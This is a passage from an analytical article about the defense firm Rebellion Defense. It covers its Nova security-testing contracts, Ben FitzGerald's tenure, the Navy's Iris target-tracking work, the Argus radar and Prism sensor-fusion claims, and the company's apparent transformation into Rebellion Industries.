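In June 2024 the register listed two remaining directors, James Murdoch of Lupa Systems and Edward Dinsmore, a non-executive adviser. Both had joined in August 2020. Their listed address in Altrincham, near Manchester, is also that of the firm acting as company secretary, so it does not show where Rebellion's people worked or whether any were left in Britain. It is unclear what the company did after that.

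### Nova's customers and how it works

The American contracts that Rebellion announced in 2023 were all for Nova, its security-testing product. The first, in February, was with SOFWERX, which finds new technology for US Special Operations Command, and the second, in April, was with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The third, in September, was with the Army's Program Executive Office for Command, Control, Communications-Tactical (PEO C3T), which buys and manages communications systems for soldiers in the field. Rebellion did not disclose what any of the three paid, according to Colin Demarest, then a reporter at the defense technology site C4ISRNET.

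Organisations that want to know how they would fare against a serious intruder can hire a red team, a group of specialists who attack the network with its owner's permission. Nova automates much of this work. In general terms, a test of this kind goes as follows:

1. The supplier sets up the software on the customer's network, and the customer agrees which systems it may attack.
2. The software chooses an attack scenario based on methods that real hackers have used.
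3. It carries out the attack. It might get into one computer through an out-of-date program, find a saved password there, and use the password to reach a second computer.
4. It reports which weaknesses let it through and which of them would do most damage to the customer's mission.
5. The customer's staff fix the worst problems and run the attack again to see whether the fixes work.

The third step is the main difference between Nova and an ordinary vulnerability scan, which lists the known flaws it finds. According to Rebellion Defense's SOFWERX release, Nova tries to establish whether an attacker could exploit a flaw and then use it to reach the organisation's data. For example, a scan might find a severe flaw on a server no intruder can reach and a minor one on a receptionist's computer. The severe flaw would normally rank first. But if the receptionist's computer holds a password that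 opens the personnel files, the minor flaw should be fixed first, and only a tool that follows the whole chain of attack will reveal this.

The same method can check a "zero trust" network, one that verifies each request even when it comes from inside. If Nova takes over one computer and then can't get any further, the checks worked, at least against that attack.

A human red team is expensive and may come once a year, while Nova can repeat its attacks whenever the customer likes. But Nova can only try methods that Rebellion has built into it, so a customer who passes every test may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Rebellion said that former red team members had built the product, which is reassuring about its design, but the company has not published test results comparing it with a human team.

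Landon Braye, a network security engineer at SOFWERX, said in the February release that Nova gave his organisation "a clear understanding of our network vulnerabilities". He was talking about SOFWERX's own network, so this sale did not put Nova on the networks of special forces units in the field.

The NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, bought Nova through a reseller called Clearshark and intended to use it to defend critical infrastructure systems. Rebellion said the order marked its expansion into the civilian side of the federal government. However, the release's subheading calls the order a follow-on contract, in almost the same words as the SOFWERX subheading seven weeks before. The rest of the release mentions no earlier sale to the agency, so someone may have copied the old subheading and forgotten to change it.

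Rebellion received the Army's award under Phase III of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which helps small companies turn government-funded research into products. The program pays for research in the first two phases, but Phase III money has to come from elsewhere in the government's budget. The award continued work from an earlier award under a sister program. According to Rebellion's September release, the Army wanted to automate Nova further and perhaps use it while software was still being written. Nova could then attack each new version, and developers could repair any weaknesses before the software reached soldiers.

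Rebellion Defense charged an annual fee for Nova based on the size of the customer's unclassified network. The fee included setup, support and routine updates. Standard customers used a copy hosted in the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. In January 2024 the Pentagon gave Nova a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 5, which Rebellion Defense described as the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information. The authorisation made Nova easier for military offices to adopt, though it did not cover classified networks.

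### FitzGerald's background and appointment

FitzGerald is an Australian who had spent much of his career studying and trying to change how the Pentagon buys things. After early jobs at technology companies including IBM, he set up the North American business of Noetic, an Australian consulting firm. He then ran the technology program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and worked on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he contributed to legislation creating new ways for the Pentagon to buy equipment.

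In 2018 and 2019 FitzGerald was executive director for strategy, data and design in the Pentagon office that oversees purchasing. The company said in its December release that he led the most significant reorganisation of defense acquisition since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, a law that reshaped the Pentagon's command structure. Demarest wrote that he helped reorganise the department's acquisition, logistics and research work. Demarest's account is easier to believe, because FitzGerald worked in an under secretary's office but was not the under secretary.

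FitzGerald had been involved with Rebellion since 2019, but his company biography, Rebellion Defense's *Ben FitzGerald*, does not make clear whether he could vote on the board at first, or whether he invested his own money, Lupa's or both. Murdoch's directorship of the British company also suggests that Lupa was involved before the 2021 funding round.

According to the same biography, he remained a partner at Lupa while he was chief executive and led its security-related technology investments. A chief executive from an investor's firm has a strong incentive to make the company worth more, but his two jobs could still conflict. For example, if Rebellion needed money and Lupa offered to buy new shares, Rebellion's other owners would want a high price and Lupa a low one. Boards usually handle this by keeping the person concerned out of the decision. There is no evidence that such a deal took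 place.

The company said the board and a search committee had unanimously endorsed FitzGerald after a comprehensive search. It did not name the committee's members or any other candidate. FitzGerald headed the board during the search, so it would have been useful to know whether he took part in it. When FitzGerald replaced him, Sowerwine joined the board and continued to advise the company on sales.

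FitzGerald had told Defense One in November that a defense startup becomes a safer business when it wins production contracts from ordinary military organisations, "Big Army, Big Navy", and its products become part of programs of record, which have their own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. He thought startups should aim for this. Research money often pays for something the military may not buy later. Of Rebellion's three American contracts that year, the Army's came closest to FitzGerald's standard, because the buyer was a regular program office and the money came from outside the research program. But the Army was still paying for further development of Nova, and the release described Nova's use in day-to-day software development only as a possibility.

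## Navy contracts, the turn to radar and Rebellion Industries, 2024 to 2026

Rebellion won three military contracts in the first four months of 2024, all under its new chief executive, Ben FitzGerald. The most important was with the Navy, which wanted Iris to help sailors pick out threats at sea. By December 2025, the company's website was advertising a small radar. By August 2026, the site belonged to a business called Rebellion Industries, which had a different chief executive.

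### The contracts of 2024 and 2025

| Date | Customer | Work | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced February 2024 | Navy, Project Overmatch | Custom software | Subcontract under Fuse |
| Awarded March 2024, announced in May | Navy, Program Executive Office Integrated Warfare Systems X | Iris, for recognising and tracking targets | Prototype agreement, won through Tradewinds |
| Announced April 2024 | Air Force, Cloud One | Nova, for testing web applications | Subcontract under Clarity Innovations |
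| Announced April 2025 | Navy, same office | Further development of Iris | 14-month extension |

Project Overmatch is the Navy's part of a Pentagon plan to share data among all the armed services and their allies. In 2020, Rebellion Defense had won the right to compete for work on the Air Force's part, the Advanced Battle Management System. For Overmatch, Rebellion planned to place engineers inside the project to write custom software, a service it called Mission Engineering. Custom work brings in money sooner than the ready-made products the founders had planned, but the company has to pay engineers again for each new job. Rebellion's first task was a modest one, to demonstrate "proof of concept opportunities", meaning early trials of what the software might do.

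The Air Force subcontract was for Nova, the company's security-testing product. Rebellion Defense said Nova would test web applications on Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, while developers were still writing them. The results would also help officials decide whether an application was safe enough to use. The Army had treated this kind of testing as a possibility in 2023, so the subcontract was a step forward for Nova. It also suited a change in Pentagon policy, from the traditional single check before approval to repeated checks of the kind Nova automates.

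Rebellion did not disclose the value of any of these contracts, so the announcements don't show federal payments by year or whether the company was growing. For the two subcontracts, the government pays Fuse and Clarity, which then pay Rebellion. The public database USAspending is meant to list direct federal payments, so even a complete version would leave that income out of Rebellion's total.

### The Tradewinds listing

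In February 2025 Iris joined the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Pentagon catalogue of AI and data products. Companies pitch their products in short videos, and assessors score them through a competitive procedure. If a product passes, the Pentagon calls it "awardable". A military office can then watch the video and negotiate a contract without running its own competition, which could save months.

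A listing does not oblige an office to buy the product. The office still has to want it, find the money and agree on a price. Federal agencies are also not obliged to buy from the company because it is on the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue from which they can order on terms the government has already negotiated.

Rebellion Defense said that the Navy chose Iris through Tradewinds in 2024, nearly a year before the listing. Tradewinds probably ran a separate competition for the Navy's need. If so, the listing did not lead to the original Navy contract, though it may have made later sales easier. Rebellion also credited Tradewinds with the 2025 extension, but the extension continued work the Navy had already started.

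### Iris at sea

The best independent account of the Navy work is Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025), although most of its technical detail comes from FitzGerald. Modern naval sensors can detect very small objects, and the crew has to work out which ones matter. Iris was supposed to run on top of a ship's existing systems and help with this. With advice from sailors, Rebellion was adapting it for the Aegis Combat System, which connects the radars and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, and the Ship Self-Defense System, used mainly on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships.

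As FitzGerald described it, Iris works largely by comparing an object's broadcast identity with how it behaves. Airliners and merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, but an enemy can broadcast a false one. If something much smaller than a passenger jet is moving very slowly but identified as an airliner, Iris should alert a sailor. It should also flag any ship travelling at 95 percent or more of its top speed, or an oil tanker going faster than any tanker ever has.

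Rebellion described the job of its Iris software as tracking, predicting and planning. Tracking means continuously recording where each object is and what it appears to be. Prediction means estimating what it will do next. For example, a boat ten nautical miles away heading straight for a warship at 30 knots will arrive in 20 minutes if it holds its course. This is easy to calculate for one boat, but a tired crew would find it very hard to keep doing so for hundreds, some of which will turn. For planning, Iris would help sailors assign weapons to targets.

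FitzGerald's examples are simple rules that a programmer could write without any machine learning. This recalls former employees' complaint in 2022 that Rebellion was selling ordinary data processing as AI. But a simple rule is easier for a sailor to check, which matters when the next step may be firing a missile. An enemy can also learn a simple rule. A hostile crew sailing a real tanker at a tanker's normal speed would not trip either speed rule. Rebellion says Iris also uses advanced machine learning, which might catch subtler patterns, but the company does not explain in its releases how the predictions work or how often they are right.

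How accurate the software needs to be depends on how the Navy uses it. Brent Sadler, a naval specialist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, told Defense One that in peacetime such tools could narrow a group of 200 fishing vessels down to the few worth watching. Suppose two of the 200 are worth watching, and the software flags both along with 5 percent of the harmless boats. The crew would have about 12 boats to look at, ten of them harmless. That list would greatly help an officer decide where to send a patrol aircraft, but it would be far too inaccurate for choosing targets. Sadler said the problem is more urgent in wartime, because the crew must anticipate where a target is going and be sure it has the right one.

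The 2024 agreement covered two prototype phases and a production phase, so it could lead to the kind of contract FitzGerald thought startups should aim for. The Navy used its "other transaction" authority, which lets the Pentagon make agreements outside many of the usual purchasing rules. In April 2025, the Navy extended the work by 14 months. FitzGerald expected to test Iris on two ships in 2026, but a Navy official said only that the service was pursuing testing plans.

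Rebellion Defense's headline announcing the extension claimed that Iris "continues to demonstrate combat readiness". This was premature, because the next phase, FitzGerald told Defense One, was meant to make sure the software worked on Navy systems in a way the Navy was comfortable with. The company also called the extension its third Navy contract win in the past year, counting Project Overmatch, which it had announced almost 14 months earlier. The Navy's decision to continue after seeing the results of the first phase is a firmer sign of progress. Fourteen months from April 2025 would run to about June 2026. It is unclear whether Iris went to sea in that time or whether the Navy moved on to production.

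Rebellion designed Iris to fit the Navy's preference for modular systems, in which one supplier's component can be swapped for another's, and the government kept full ownership of the data. These terms made sense for the Navy, but they left Rebellion's software dependent on other companies' sensors and fairly easy for a competitor to replace.

### Argus, Prism and the Sensor OS

In a copy of the website saved in November 2025, the menu lists only one product, Rebellion Defense's Iris. Nova was no longer listed, though Rebellion may still have been supporting customers who had bought it.

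The radar business appeared on the site soon afterwards, though it may have begun months earlier. According to the data behind Rebellion Defense's new "About" page, someone uploaded its pictures and made the last edit within two hours on December 17, 2025. The company was now offering what it called the world's first "Sensor OS" (operating system), a three-part product that includes a radar as well as software.

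Rebellion Defense's *Modular multi-band radar* describes the radar, Argus, as small enough to hold in your hands and able to detect drone swarms, small drones and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Argus is an active electronically scanned array, a flat panel of many small transmitters and receivers. It can point its beam in a new direction almost instantly by adjusting the timing of the signal from each one, so it doesn't need a turning dish. It also works in several frequency bands. Lower frequencies generally suit long-range searches, and higher ones give finer detail.

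It is difficult to make such a radar both small and long-range. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar needs 16 times the power to detect the same object twice as far away. A small antenna also spreads the beam more widely and catches less of the echo, and a small drone reflects very little. Rebellion calls the design modular, so several panels working together might make up for some of this. But the company gives no range for Argus against any target, so a buyer cannot judge the main claim.

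Prism does the sensor fusion, combining readings from several sensors into one track of each object. For example, a radar might measure a boat's distance, while a camera captures its shape and a radio receiver picks up the name it broadcasts. Without fusion, an operator might see the boat as three objects. Rebellion Defense says Prism can combine more than 40 such feeds.

The company also claims that Prism tracks more than 16,000 objects at once and classifies threats with 99.7 percent accuracy in less than a fifth of a second. It cites no test for these figures. Even if the accuracy figure is right, it is little help in judging Prism. If it applies to every object, Prism would misclassify 48 of the 16,000. If only ten of the objects were real threats, a program that called everything harmless would be right 99.94 percent of the time while missing all ten. More useful measures would be the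 share of real threats Prism catches and the number of false alarms it raises.

Iris, the third part, is now a console where an operator sees the combined picture and decides what to do. It still maps, tracks and predicts, but it gets its data from Prism. Rebellion may have split the old Iris in two or given its name to a new product. The Navy contract is therefore poor evidence for the new console and no evidence for the radar.

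Selling this combination is very different from selling software alone. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, while every radar needs parts, a factory, testing and someone to repair it in the field. A design fault in a radar may also require a hardware recall, whereas software can often be fixed with an update. But a company with its own radar can collect its own data, which Rebellion had struggled to get from the government since its work on Project Maven. It can also sell a complete system to customers with no sensors, such as power station owners.

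The Sensor OS was for "commercial and defense needs" from the start, a reversal from 2021, when the founders had insisted on selling only to defense and security customers. Rebellion Defense argued that cheap drones could evade traditional radar and do millions of dollars of damage to military and commercial sites, so radar had to become much cheaper and easier to move. The armed forces could use Argus in place of older radars or alongside them.

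The commercial side looked unfinished, however. In a December 2025 copy, Rebellion Defense's page for commercial customers still had filler text under two headings, threat detection and weather monitoring. The filler was a note about giving an "in depth view on how Rebellion helps on this industry". A company with paying customers in those industries would probably have had something to put there, though a careless web designer can leave filler on the page of a good product.

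### Rebellion Industries

By August 2026 a long letter about protecting critical infrastructure had replaced the December home page at Rebellion Defense's old web address. Shu Chowdhury signed it as "Founder & CEO, Rebellion Industries". His main example was the data center. Banks, hospitals, airlines and police forces all depend on data centers, which depend on power lines and substations that were not built to withstand an attack. Chowdhury also wanted to detect dangerous weather and sea conditions, which can throw a supply ship against an oil rig. He imagined the protected sites eventually forming a national network, with each new site adding to the intelligence available to the others.

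The letter uses the present tense for Argus, which "sees what current systems can't", but the future tense for the complete system, which "will allow" operators to build their shield. Chowdhury writes that the company's mission starts with solving the problem of perception, "And we soon will", so by his own account the work was not finished. Some version of Argus probably existed by then and the complete system probably did not, although he offers no proof of either. The pages about the radar name no customer, price, delivery or field test. The earlier claim that the products work in desert heat of 120°F and Arctic cold of -40°F also appears without a test to support it.

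A development page for the new site adds a second sensor product called "spectrum", without explaining it. It also describes how operators would receive alerts and suggested responses, then command "effectors", the weapons or other devices that stop a threat. Rebellion Defense labels Argus "active" there and gives it a model number and a delay of under 8 milliseconds. The same delay appears beside Prism, so these labels are probably decoration and shouldn't count as evidence of a working radar.

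It is also unclear how Rebellion Defense became Rebellion Industries. Chowdhury was not one of the three people who founded Rebellion Defense in 2019, and the home page has no biography of him. The closest explanation is on the December 2025 page, where Rebellion Defense calls itself "an old name given new meaning" and a "newly-formed alliance" of veterans, technologists, academics and engineers from Aegis. The company does not name the engineers. Rebellion had been fitting Iris to Aegis for the Navy and may have met them through that work.

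Rebellion Defense may have changed its name and hired a radar team, merged with a radar startup, or sold its name and some of its software to one. Chowdhury's title makes a simple change of name less likely, since a newly hired chief executive would not normally call himself the founder. A sale of the name alone also seems less likely, because Iris survived and the December site kept the old company's Navy announcements. A merger, or a sale that included the software, fits these clues best, but the evidence is indirect. The company announces no transaction on its pages, and a merger certificate or a registered change of name would be much better evidence.

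FitzGerald's departure is just as hard to date. He was chief executive in April 2025, when he spoke to Defense One. A copy of Rebellion Defense's old team page saved in January 2026 still listed him, with Tony Ierardi as chief operating officer. However, the company may have forgotten to take the page down after the December relaunch. He therefore left the post between April 2025 and August 2026, though he may have stayed on in another role or as an investor.

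Neither the December pages nor Chowdhury's letter names an owner. If Rebellion Industries is the same legal company under a new name, the investors who valued it at $1.15 billion in 2021 and Chris Lynch, one of its largest shareholders in 2023, still own shares unless they have sold them. If it is a new company that bought the name and the software, they may own none of it.
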